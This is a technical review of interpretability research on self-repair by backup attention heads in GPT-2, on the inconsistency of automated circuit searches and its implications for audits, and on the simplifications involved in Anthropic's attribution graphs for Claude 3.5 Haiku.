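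A more speculative explanation for heads taking over a job is the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each layer corrects some of the remaining error in the running total, which serves as a draft of the answer. Several heads may then be able to copy a name, but the first to do so also removes the signal that a name is needed. Consistent with this, the backup heads copy names in some other texts even when no head is missing, and they began to do so in this task when they received the input that the primary name movers normally read. However, the model did not seem to compensate for losing heads with more basic jobs, such as attending to the previous word.

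### Conditional co-ablation

If backups appear only after a removal, researchers could look for them by removing the known parts first. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, starts with a set of primary parts S, here the three name movers. For every other head u, it calculates

score(u) = E(effect of removing u after S) − E(effect of removing u alone).

E is the variance of the changes in all the words' scores, with each word weighted by its original probability, averaged over the prompts. The method can be used without knowing which name is right, and it subtracts whatever importance a head already had in the intact model.

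Gong and colleagues proved that measuring the intact model one head at a time can be insufficient. In their example, the output is q + (1 − q)b. Here q is 1 when the primary parts are present and 0 when they are gone, and b, the backup's activity, is 1 unless someone removes the backup. Another part is equally active but has no connection to the output.

| | Nothing else removed | Backup removed | Unconnected part removed |
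|---|---|---|---|
| Primary parts present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Primary parts removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the two parts are equally active, and slightly changing or removing either one has no effect. They differ only in the second row.

The growth in a head's effect also has an exact meaning in terms of interactions. In this formula, the interaction I of a group is what remains of its joint effect after subtracting the single effects and the interactions of all smaller groups within it. For two parts this is the familiar pairwise interaction, which geneticists measure with a multiplicative rule. With three primary heads a, b and c,

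effect of u after S − effect of u alone = I(u,a) + I(u,b) + I(u,c) + I(u,a,b) + I(u,a,c) + I(u,b,c) + I(u,a,b,c).

If any one of the four heads were enough to produce the answer, just as any one lamp is enough in the three-lamp room, only the last term would be nonzero. Removing the three primary heads and then u would still reveal that term. The formula holds for any system, so it isn't evidence about GPT-2, and it doesn't show which terms are large or whether some cancel. In GPT-2, a version of the method that counted only pairs did almost as well as the full method, which suggests that the higher terms matter little there.

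### How well it finds the backups

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the primary name movers and checked where Wang and colleagues' eight backup heads fell in the ranking. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Method | Recovery score |
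|---|---|
| Best of the standard measures on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of each head after S is gone, with nothing subtracted | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation, pairs only | 0.927 |
| How closely each head's activity follows the name movers', intact model | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The gap between 0.665 and 0.941 makes the method look better than it is. Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the same three heads, so a method that repeats the removal has an advantage. Comparing 0.941 with 0.758 is fairer, and it shows that the subtraction helps. The score of 0.93 shows that the intact model contains clues to which heads are backups. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only measurements of one head at a time, because the method that scored 0.93 compares heads with each other. Even with a score of 0.941, only four of the first eight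 heads in the ranking were documented backups.

The matched controls are stronger evidence because they test whether any large enough disturbance would make the same heads respond. Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change in the output. With these sets as S, the recovery score fell to 0.40, with a spread of 0.13, so the result depends on which heads are missing.

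They also tested whether the backups' response matters. After removing the name movers, they held the eight documented backups at their original outputs so that they couldn't respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Doing the same to the method's own top eight heads lowered the margin by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the random result varied widely.

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. The score correlated positively with how much each head repaired the damage in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads it selected completed a different circuit better than random heads did. They also did better than the next most likely heads of the same type, a tougher control, in five of the eight models.

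### The counterweight account

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until a failure activates them. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the parts that seem to compensate were coupled to the removed part and opposed its signal all along, so the removal releases this opposition rather than switching on a backup.

Removing a part once can't resolve the question, because it shows the part's contribution only before and after. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal gradually. They tested four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 9 billion weights. They gave each model pairs of statements that differed in only one fact and asked whether each statement was true. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer.

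The dose, λ, measures the core's signal. At λ = 1 a core neuron has its normal activity for the statement, at −1 it has its activity for the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. If the neuron's activity is 6 for the true statement and 2 for the false one, replacing it with the average, 4, gives a dose of 0 for both. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 for the true statement, which reverses the signal and doubles its size, and +2 for the false one, which doubles the signal without reversing it. Two studies that "remove" the same part in different ways may therefore be quite different experiments.

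At each dose, they measured how much a later part r contributed to the right answer. They did this by replacing its activity with its activity on the opposite statement, and recording how far the margin fell. Their law is a straight line:

contribution of r = own + γλ.

The constant "own" is what r contributes independently of the core, and γ is a fixed slope. A part with a positive slope is called a relay, and one with a negative slope is called a counterweight. For one neuron in Gemma, the fitted line for true statements has own = −0.33 and γ = −0.73. The neuron contributes −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at dose 0 and +0.40 at dose −1. It works against the right answer in the intact model, and does so less as the core's signal fades.

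Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 neurons and similar small components that the core could influence, chosen because their weights linked them to words such as "true" or "lie". Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted most of the variation at ½ and −½, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 across the four models.

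These predictions show that the response is smooth but not that it is straight, because the extra doses lie between the fitted ones. A curve through the same three points predicted the responses at the extra doses with about a sixth of the straight line's squared error. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this and found that the curvature was small. The law fails beyond −1, where the response levels off.

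### Seven of ten heads in GPT-2

They then applied the same test to name prediction, pairing each sentence with a copy in which the two names were swapped. The core consisted of two of the three primary name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9 (the first number is the layer). Ten heads in later layers could respond.

| Head | Role | Slope γ | Fits the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
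| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup, but not one of Wang and colleagues' eight | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Primary name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No, the response is curved |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No, no clear response |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No, no clear response |

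All seven heads that fit are counterweights, but head 10.7 has a far steeper slope than the rest. It lowers the score of whatever word the model is about to predict, so this reduction shrinks when the prediction weakens. Head 10.7 also explains one of the exceptions, head 11.10, which responds to the core largely through 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 as well, the response of 11.10 became a straight line.

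The law explains less about the backups. Of the reachable backups, heads 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 most resemble name movers, but two of them did not measurably respond and the third responded only weakly. The count of seven also depends somewhat on how the analysis is done. All ten heads pass if the reference values are chosen differently, and two of the reachable heads no longer pass if the measurements at the normal dose are left out.

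### A brake or a backup

The two accounts use different terms but agree on several points. In both, the weights stay fixed, other heads' contributions change when the name movers' signal disappears, and single removals underestimate the name movers' importance. Both also treat the rescaling of the running total as a minor cause of these changes in their own experiments. When Gong and colleagues prevented the rescaling, the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth. Gong and colleagues also don't claim that the real backups are completely dormant. The eight together contributed 0.57 directly to the margin before the removal and 1.68 after it, and their response grew as more of the name movers were removed.

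A negative slope is consistent with either account. Suppose the name movers normally add 4 to the margin. A later head could be a brake that subtracts half of what they add, or a proportional backup that supplies half of any shortfall below 4.

| Name movers add | Brake adds | Margin with brake | Backup adds | Margin with backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
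| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Both responses are straight lines with the same slope, and in either case removing the name movers lowers the right answer's score by 2 instead of 4. Both couplings also exist before the removal, so Ahmad and colleagues would call both heads counterweights. But only the brake works against the right answer in the intact model, and only the backup helps produce it after the removal. The Gemma neuron is a brake at normal doses, whereas Wang and colleagues' eight heads together are not, because their direct contribution was already positive before the removal.

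An experiment could separate the two accounts by weakening all three primary name movers in small steps, from their normal outputs until none of the signal remained, and recording each backup's contribution at every step. If a backup switches on, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise. If the coupling is fixed, the contribution should change from the first step, and the slope measured with tiny changes to the intact model should predict the result of complete removal. Ahmad and colleagues' results favour a fixed coupling for the heads that fit their law, but they left the third name mover free to respond and tested no dose between 1 and ½. Freezing the backups, as Gong and colleagues did, wouldn't help because it would block the repair under either account.

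The same experiment should also record whether each head helps or hinders the right answer before the first step, since the slope alone can't distinguish a head that hinders the right answer from a backup head.

### Whether this is degeneracy

A backup that copies "Mary" when the name movers are gone counts as degenerate under Edelman and Gally's broad definition, but a brake that eases off and the rescaling of the total don't, because neither does the name movers' job. The amount of self-repair is therefore a poor measure of degeneracy. By the numbers in the table, a model with only a brake would show as much self-repair as one with a real backup, but its margin would fall to zero.

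GPT-2 probably has some degeneracy in the broad sense. Several of the backup heads have different weights from the name movers and attend to names differently, and preventing the backups as a group from responding measurably worsens name prediction. Ahmad and colleagues' account doesn't rule this out, since one head can do the same job as another through a fixed coupling.

Whitacre and Bender's narrower definition also requires the parts to do different jobs in other conditions. For a language model, the relevant conditions are different texts, because nobody removes its heads in ordinary use. Rushing and Nanda made a start by observing that the backups copy names in some other texts. A fuller test would compare the primary and backup heads across a large sample of ordinary text, looking for passages where only one group copies the name and passages where the two groups do unrelated things.

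## Repeated circuit searches: one mechanism or several?

Wang and colleagues traced the name-prediction circuit by hand, one path at a time. Automation makes it practical to repeat the search many times for the same behaviour, with different prompts or settings, and the resulting circuits usually differ. The model might have several mechanisms for the behaviour, or the searches might be finding different parts of a single mechanism. Some of the circuits might also be poor descriptions of the model.

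Two studies from 2026 reached nearly opposite answers, and a third tested every subset of small groups of neurons. All three are recent preprints that cover only small models and a few simple tasks, and two of them are by a single author.

### How a search prunes connections

A circuit search treats the model as a network of attention heads and MLP layers, with a connection wherever one part's output can feed into another's input. The best-known method is ACDC, from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It needs pairs of prompts, each made up of a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that lacks the information the behaviour depends on.

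ACDC works backwards from the output, one connection at a time. It replaces the activation that a connection carries with the one from the corrupted prompt, and measures how much further this moves the circuit's output from the full model's. The usual measure is KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of word probabilities match and grows as they diverge. ACDC permanently removes connection e if

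KL(full model, circuit without e) − KL(full model, circuit) < τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that usually reproduces the model less closely.

ACDC has to make an arbitrary choice when connections are interchangeable. If either of two connections is enough for the behaviour, it removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other.

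A small change in the prompts can have the same effect as a change in the order. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold of about 0.00063 for a model with 160 million weights. If the measured effect of removing a connection is 0.0006 on one sample of prompts and 0.0007 on another, ACDC removes the connection in one search and keeps it in the other, so every later test starts from a different circuit in each search.

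ACDC has to rerun the model for every connection, and a model with 410 million weights has about 80,000 connections. Attribution patching methods are faster because they use gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. They keep the connections with the largest estimates, but these may not form a working circuit because each connection is scored separately.

### Replacement values and success measures

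The result also depends on what replaces the missing activations. Researchers have three common options:

- **Zero.** This is simple, but the model may never produce a zero there in normal use, so the damage may come from the strange value and not from the loss of information.
- **An average over many prompts.** This is usually gentler, but as with the crab neurons, the average may be unlike any real case.
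- **The activation from a similar prompt.** This is more realistic, but it removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. Anything they have in common stays in place, and the search will tend to leave it out of the circuit.

The circuit a search finds also depends on the success measure. In name prediction, a connection might raise the scores of "Mary" and "John" equally. Removing it leaves the margin between them unchanged, so a search that uses the margin will discard it. Removing it also changes the probabilities of all the other words, so a search that uses KL divergence may keep it. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe an earlier study of name prediction in which no single combination of replacement and measure recovered all the heads in the known circuit.

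### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the settings fixed for each model and varied the words in the prompts. They used five models from Pythia, a family of language models with public training text, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to copy a word. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. In the corrupted prompt, different random words replace the repeated five.

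Earlier research had found that models copy rare words less reliably than common ones, so models might use a separate mechanism for rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training text, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They matched the bands for word length and used only lower-case words. They ran ACDC three times per condition, with new words each time, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

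The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections found in both, divided by the number found in either. In the largest model, the average overlap was 38.5% for circuits from the same band and 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The gap was similarly small in the other models, at 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points, though statistically reliable. Most of the difference between a rare-word circuit and a common-word circuit would therefore have appeared even if the researchers had repeated the search with other words from the same band.

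The circuits differed much less in what they could do. In the four larger models, each circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own band, and the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The smallest model did poorly on the task, so its results are harder to interpret.

These shared connections include a mechanism researchers already knew from other copying tasks. One type of head records which word came before each word. Another, called an induction head, uses that record to find the earlier occurrence of a repeated word and copies what followed it. The heads that behaved this way on the copying prompts were concentrated among the parts that every condition shared. This is good evidence that the models copy rare and common words in the same way.

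Two of the other tests are less conclusive than they look. In one, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the core of connections that all five conditions shared, then added those they classed as specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the gain carried over. But in every model, the gain almost exactly equals the difference in accuracy between the core and a full circuit, and elsewhere they attribute nearly all of that difference to connections that several bands share. The test may therefore have added everything outside the core, including many connections that one would expect to work for other bands.

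In the other test, they copied the model's running total at the last word from one prompt into another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. But these figures come from late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the running total may already contain the answer. Two different mechanisms could therefore also pass the test if they wrote the answer in the same form.

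The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable either. In the largest model, circuits found with the two more common bands scored 71.7% on the two rarer bands, whose own circuits averaged about 83%. Circuits found with the rarer bands showed no such loss on the more common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits had more connections and contained most of those in the common-word circuits. If they are right, a common-word circuit can lack some of what rare words need without being a different mechanism.

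### Could the tests have found two mechanisms?

Finding no difference is informative only if the method could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt. After the other, it had to use only the final query and look up the answer in a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised rule, while removing the MLP layers after the first layer damaged the memorised rule but not copying.

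Only these six models entered the comparison.

| | Searches for the same rule | Searches for different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits | 79% | 21% |
| Share of the gain that carries over | Not reported | About −6% |

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on prompts from another search for the same rule, and it kept 99.9% of its accuracy. Adding connections found for one rule did not improve performance on the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms that use largely separate parts, but these results don't show that they would detect two that share most of their heads, which may be more common in a language model.

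They can also miss small differences. Under the main method, each model had a statistically significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on the band used for the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to the replacement values because it disappeared when they used zeros. But zeros reduced the three larger models' accuracy to almost nothing, which left little to compare. When they used averages, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points but was not statistically significant. Slight specialisation therefore remains possible.

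A smaller replication tested whether the models chose "is" or "are" correctly when another noun stood between the subject and the verb. The circuits again carried over well between frequency bands. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger in this task, so the size difference may be specific to copying.

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish between an unstable search, a task for which several small circuits are sufficient, and a model with several independent routes to the answer. They consider their evidence direct for the first two but not for the third, which is the one that would count as degeneracy in the model. Testing for degeneracy would require removing several circuits separately and together, as geneticists do with pairs of yeast genes.

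### Testing parts and testing connections

The way researchers test a circuit can also make it seem better than it is. Suppose a head has 100 outgoing connections and the search keeps three. If researchers test individual connections, they leave those three intact and replace the other 97. Testing whole parts instead leaves all 100 intact, so the circuit may succeed because of connections that the search rejected.

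Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the core that all five conditions shared. In the largest model, the core scored about 12% accuracy when they tested its connections and about 97% when they tested whole heads and layers. In the smallest model, the two scores differed by 22 points. The core seems to be an almost complete explanation at the level of heads and layers, but it leaves out most of what the model needs at the level of connections.

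They compare this with Hoel's theory of causal emergence, because the coarser test treats many different circuits as one. The comparison is loose, since they did not calculate effective information or show that the coarser description has its own law. Even without the comparison, a test of parts is enough to support a claim about which heads matter, but not about how they are wired, which requires a test of connections.

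### 15,840 ways to analyse one behaviour

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) did the reverse of Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiment. He kept the behaviour fixed, studying name prediction in GPT-2 small, and varied the analysis. He varied seven choices, including the replacement value, the success measure and the required level of performance. He took several options for each from published software and tried all the compatible combinations. He registered his plan and decision rules before the main run.

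One of the seven search objectives crashed every time, leaving 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the required level of performance. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program converted into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. The statement listed the layers that contained most of the circuit and classified it as sparse, moderate or distributed across many parts.

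| Main layers | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

Mahale then calculated how often two randomly chosen analyses would produce different statements. With so many circuits, this is very nearly 1 minus the sum of the squared shares:

1 − (0.411² + 0.285² + 0.087² + …) = 0.732.

Two analysts with different but defensible settings would disagree 73.2% of the time. If they agreed on the success measure, they would still disagree 59.4% of the time. Agreeing on any one of the other choices instead would reduce disagreement much less. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

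Mahale knew of Bayat Makou and colleagues' results and considered whether his circuits might also be interchangeable. If they were, he argued, they should get the same prompts right and the same prompts wrong. Two circuits gave matching results (both right or both wrong) on 60.3% of prompts, but circuits with the same accuracies would often match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

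Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mahale's value was 0.015. He concluded that the circuits did different things, and that the conflicting statements were not just different descriptions of one mechanism.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | Copying a word | Predicting a name |
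| What varied | The words in the prompts | The settings of the analysis |
| Main search method | Removing connections one at a time | Ranking connections by estimated effect |
| Circuit sizes within one model | Averages differ by less than a third | 10 to 10,000 connections |
| Main test of function | Accuracy under other conditions | Agreement on individual prompts |

Circuit size explains much of the conflict. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 connections, and more than a quarter had 10,000. A circuit of 10 connections can't overlap with one of 10,000 by more than 0.1%, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. The number of circuits he reports at each size implies that about 47% of pairs differ in size by a factor of 25 or more, which limits their overlap to 4%. The median overlap of 4% would therefore be low almost regardless of which connections the searches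 found.

A circuit's size also affects which statement it leads to. Those same counts imply that all 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the statement "early and distributed", and that most of the "late and sparse" statements came from circuits with 10 connections. The two statements may not conflict. The circuit that Wang and colleagues traced for this task begins with heads in early layers and ends with name movers in late ones, so a search that keeps only the last few steps will lead to a different statement than one that keeps almost everything. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement rate fell from 73.2% to 27.5%. Random circuits of equal size disagreed 42.3% of the time, so the searches had found some real structure.

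Many of his circuits also perform poorly. Accuracy rose from 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% for the largest. If a circuit counts as correct whenever it scores the right name above the wrong one, 51% is about what guessing would achieve. These circuits could still pass because one of the four success measures, comprehensiveness, tests how much performance drops when the circuit is removed. Removing a circuit can hurt performance even if that circuit can't do the task alone. Comprehensiveness accounts for just over half of the 7,561 circuits. By contrast, Bayat Makou and colleagues chose settings that gave both small circuits and good performance.

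The search method may have contributed to the variation Mahale found. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a form of attribution patching to find copying circuits of the same sizes as ACDC's. In the four larger models, these circuits had at most 15% accuracy, far below ACDC's. The attribution patching circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to reach half of the full model's accuracy. Mahale relied on methods from this family, so some of his variation may come from circuits that do not work, although the methods may perform better on name prediction.

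Poor circuits cannot explain the whole functional result, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest and most accurate circuits. But kappa is a strict measure when errors are rare. Suppose two circuits each answer 95 of 100 prompts correctly. If their five errors fall on different prompts, they agree 90% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is slightly negative, even though both circuits do the task well. If both fail on the same five prompts, kappa is 1. At this accuracy, kappa depends entirely on whether a few failures overlap, and those failures might be near-ties that any small change would reverse.

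Bayat Makou and colleagues also calculated kappa. It was only 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands, although accuracy carried over well, so a low kappa is compatible with good transfer. Kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band, but that value is hard to interpret because each repeated search had its own test sentences. The range of 0.15 to 0.27 is still well above 0.015, so the choice of measure does not remove the conflict.

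The effect of the task is unknown because neither study tested the other's task. Copying may have one dominant mechanism, whereas for name prediction GPT-2 has backup heads that can also produce the right name. The best comparison would keep only name-prediction circuits of similar size that retain, say, 80% of the model's accuracy, and then test them on other prompts. Mahale has registered a repeat on Pythia-160m, one of the models Bayat Makou and colleagues used, but had not run it when he published. The repeat would separate the effect of the model from that of the settings, but not from that of the task.

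For now, the evidence better supports one copying mechanism than several. Mahale has shown that defensible settings can produce incompatible reports, but not that GPT-2 has several mechanisms for predicting names.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Both studies depend on which circuits a search happens to find. Testing every combination of neurons avoids this, but is feasible only for small groups. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of 12-neuron groups in pretrained language models. Méloux and colleagues had earlier done an almost exhaustive search, but in tiny XOR networks.

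Yavuz started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. The model Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 24%. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 91%. The neurons clearly mattered, but he wanted to know how many of them were necessary and whether others could have had the same effect.

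The model Goodfire studied was too large for Yavuz's hardware, so he tested neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights instead. He used questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where a model must first identify Simba and then Scar. For each question, he chose 12 influential neurons and gave them the activations they had when the model answered only the first step.

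This made the models prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, where a case is one question in one model. Twelve randomly chosen neurons never had this effect. A few of the 12 selected neurons were often enough, although on the *Lion King* question the smallest effective subset ranged from four neurons in one model to eight in another. In 17 of the 28 cases, two non-overlapping subsets could each change the model's preference.

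This result is easy to mistake for evidence of two separate mechanisms. Suppose six neurons each shift the margin by 1. If the right answer leads by 2.5, any three of them can reverse the lead, so two separate groups of three can each do it. If it leads by 3.5, four neurons are necessary, and any two groups of four overlap. The number of separate groups therefore depends on the model's confidence, even when the neurons are the same.

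Yavuz's measurements roughly fit this picture. The sum of the neurons' individual effects, scaled down somewhat, accounted for most of the variation between subsets. Separate effective subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in 4 of 13 where it was more confident. He chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data, so this result is exploratory. The subsets are also different ways to change an answer, and the intact model may not use them as alternative ways to produce it.

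### A large effect without specific content

In another experiment, Yavuz gave a model with 0.6 billion weights ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. He found 12 neurons that reduced the margin by 27% when set to zero, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 had a similar effect on reworded questions and on ten new ones. By the usual standards, these neurons seem to be part of how the model answers questions about capitals.

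But when he gave the same neurons their activations from questions about other capitals, the margin barely changed. Their activity was nearly constant, typically about 2.5 in size and only about 0.1 from its average on other questions. The answer depended on this constant signal, but the signal showed no sign of carrying information about Paris or any other city. Setting it to zero did damage much as disabling a transistor could stop Donkey Kong, although no transistor was specific to that game.

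A control with random neurons cannot reveal this, because it shows only that the chosen neurons matter more than most. Replacing the chosen neurons' activity with values from other questions tests whether they carry anything specific to the question. In the two-step experiment, values from a different question substantially reduced the margin, so those neurons were sensitive to content. Part of the change therefore came from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying the first-step answer.

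These results apply to 12 neurons that Yavuz selected partly for their individual effects, so he could have missed neurons that matter only in combination. He intervened only at the last position in the prompt and used one random group per question as a control.

### What an audit could rely on

Mahale is mainly concerned with what happens when a company uses a circuit as official evidence. As he quotes it, the EU AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". People affected by certain automated decisions also have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. None of the passages he quotes requires a circuit, but a company might offer one to comply.

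An auditor would then need to know whether another competent analyst would reach the same conclusion. Mahale proposes that a company list the defensible settings, with a source for each, and report what fraction of them lead to the statement it wants to file. A statement would be acceptable at a tolerance α if at least a fraction 1 − α of the settings supported it. The loosest tolerance he considered, 20%, requires 80% support. His most common statement had 41.1% support, and even the simplest version for an affected person, with only two possible statements, reached only 72.9%. The Act does not include this test, and GPT-2 small is not a high-risk system.

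His criterion would be better than filing a single circuit without mentioning the alternatives, but it measures agreement, not accuracy. His circuits with 5,000 or more connections all produced the same statement, so they would pass. Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections also all produced a single statement, because they touch every part of the model. A statement can therefore stay the same across circuits and still contain almost no information about how the model works. The company also chooses which settings to list, so it could pick a narrow set that all produce the same statement.

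An auditor could reduce these problems by requiring every circuit to meet a minimum performance level and comparing the results with random circuits of the same size. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, keeping the connections that most of them find, and then testing the circuit on other kinds of input. If the company names particular neurons, the auditor should also ask for Yavuz's control, which uses activations from other questions.

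## Feature graphs of large language models: what each simplification loses

Circuit searches need a list of parts, and the obvious parts of a language model are hard to interpret. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

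In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method that replaces a language model's neurons with features and diagrams how the features affect one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Getting from the model's weights to a readable account takes several simplifications, and each loses something.

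### Replacing neurons with features

The replacement is a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the model's running total at one layer and stays at zero unless its input passes a threshold. Its output then helps to stand in for the MLP neurons of that layer and every later one. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × (penalty on active features).

The error term trains the features to reproduce the MLP layers' output, and the penalty keeps few features active at a time. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per word or word fragment. Another, for an 18-layer research model, had 10 million features and an average of 88 active.

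The reconstruction error, relative to the size of the original outputs, was about 11.5% in the research model and 21.7% in Haiku. Errors also accumulate from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the research model's neurons with features, its most likely next word matched the original's 50% of the time. They used only prompts where the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, so this is not the rate for ordinary text.

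### Making the match exact

The replacement model gives a different answer from the original half the time, so it cannot explain a particular answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back whatever the features missed, as fixed amounts called error nodes. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine the positions each head reads from, and the factors that rescale the running total. These changes force the output to match the original model's exactly, however much the features missed.

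Freezing these values makes each feature's input the sum of contributions from other features. If a feature has activity 3 and its connection to another feature has strength 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to the other's input. The network of contributions leading from the prompt to the answer is called an attribution graph.

Two scores measure how much of a graph is explained rather than left as error. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that can be traced all the way back to the words of the prompt. The completeness score gives partial credit. It is the share of the input to the important nodes that does not come from errors. In one example, where the research model produced the word "telephone", the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the completeness score was almost the same, at 0.78, but the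 replacement score fell to 0.37.

Cross-layer features do better partly because they shorten the paths. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, the layer-by-layer version showed a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed this path into features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model builds up the signal over many layers, the graph omits that process.

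Sometimes a graph has too many error nodes to explain a model's behavior. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written with scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.

Frozen attention hides other mechanisms. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph links the answer to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it. Induction heads perform this lookup, so the method misses one of the best-understood mechanisms in language models.

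The graphs also show only active features. Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know that these features were inactive, and has to guess which of the millions of inactive features to add to the graph.

### Pruning, grouping and naming

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Pruning ranks the nodes by their total influence on the answer and removes the weakest, then does the same for connections. The default settings leave about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections, and reduce completeness by about 20%. For a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of a fictional security group, the trade-off looks like this:

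| Influence that pruning aims to keep | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers then group the remaining features by hand. In another acronym prompt, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalization. Treating them as one is reasonable because the acronym depends only on the word beginning with D. In a prompt where capitalization mattered, the same grouping would hide an important difference. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

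Naming the groups adds further errors. Arithmetic allows an unusually strict check of the names, because researchers can record a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. This check showed that Ameisen and colleagues had mislabelled several features when they relied on examples of text. For instance, they had labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They expected such mistakes to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as the many degrees of refusal.

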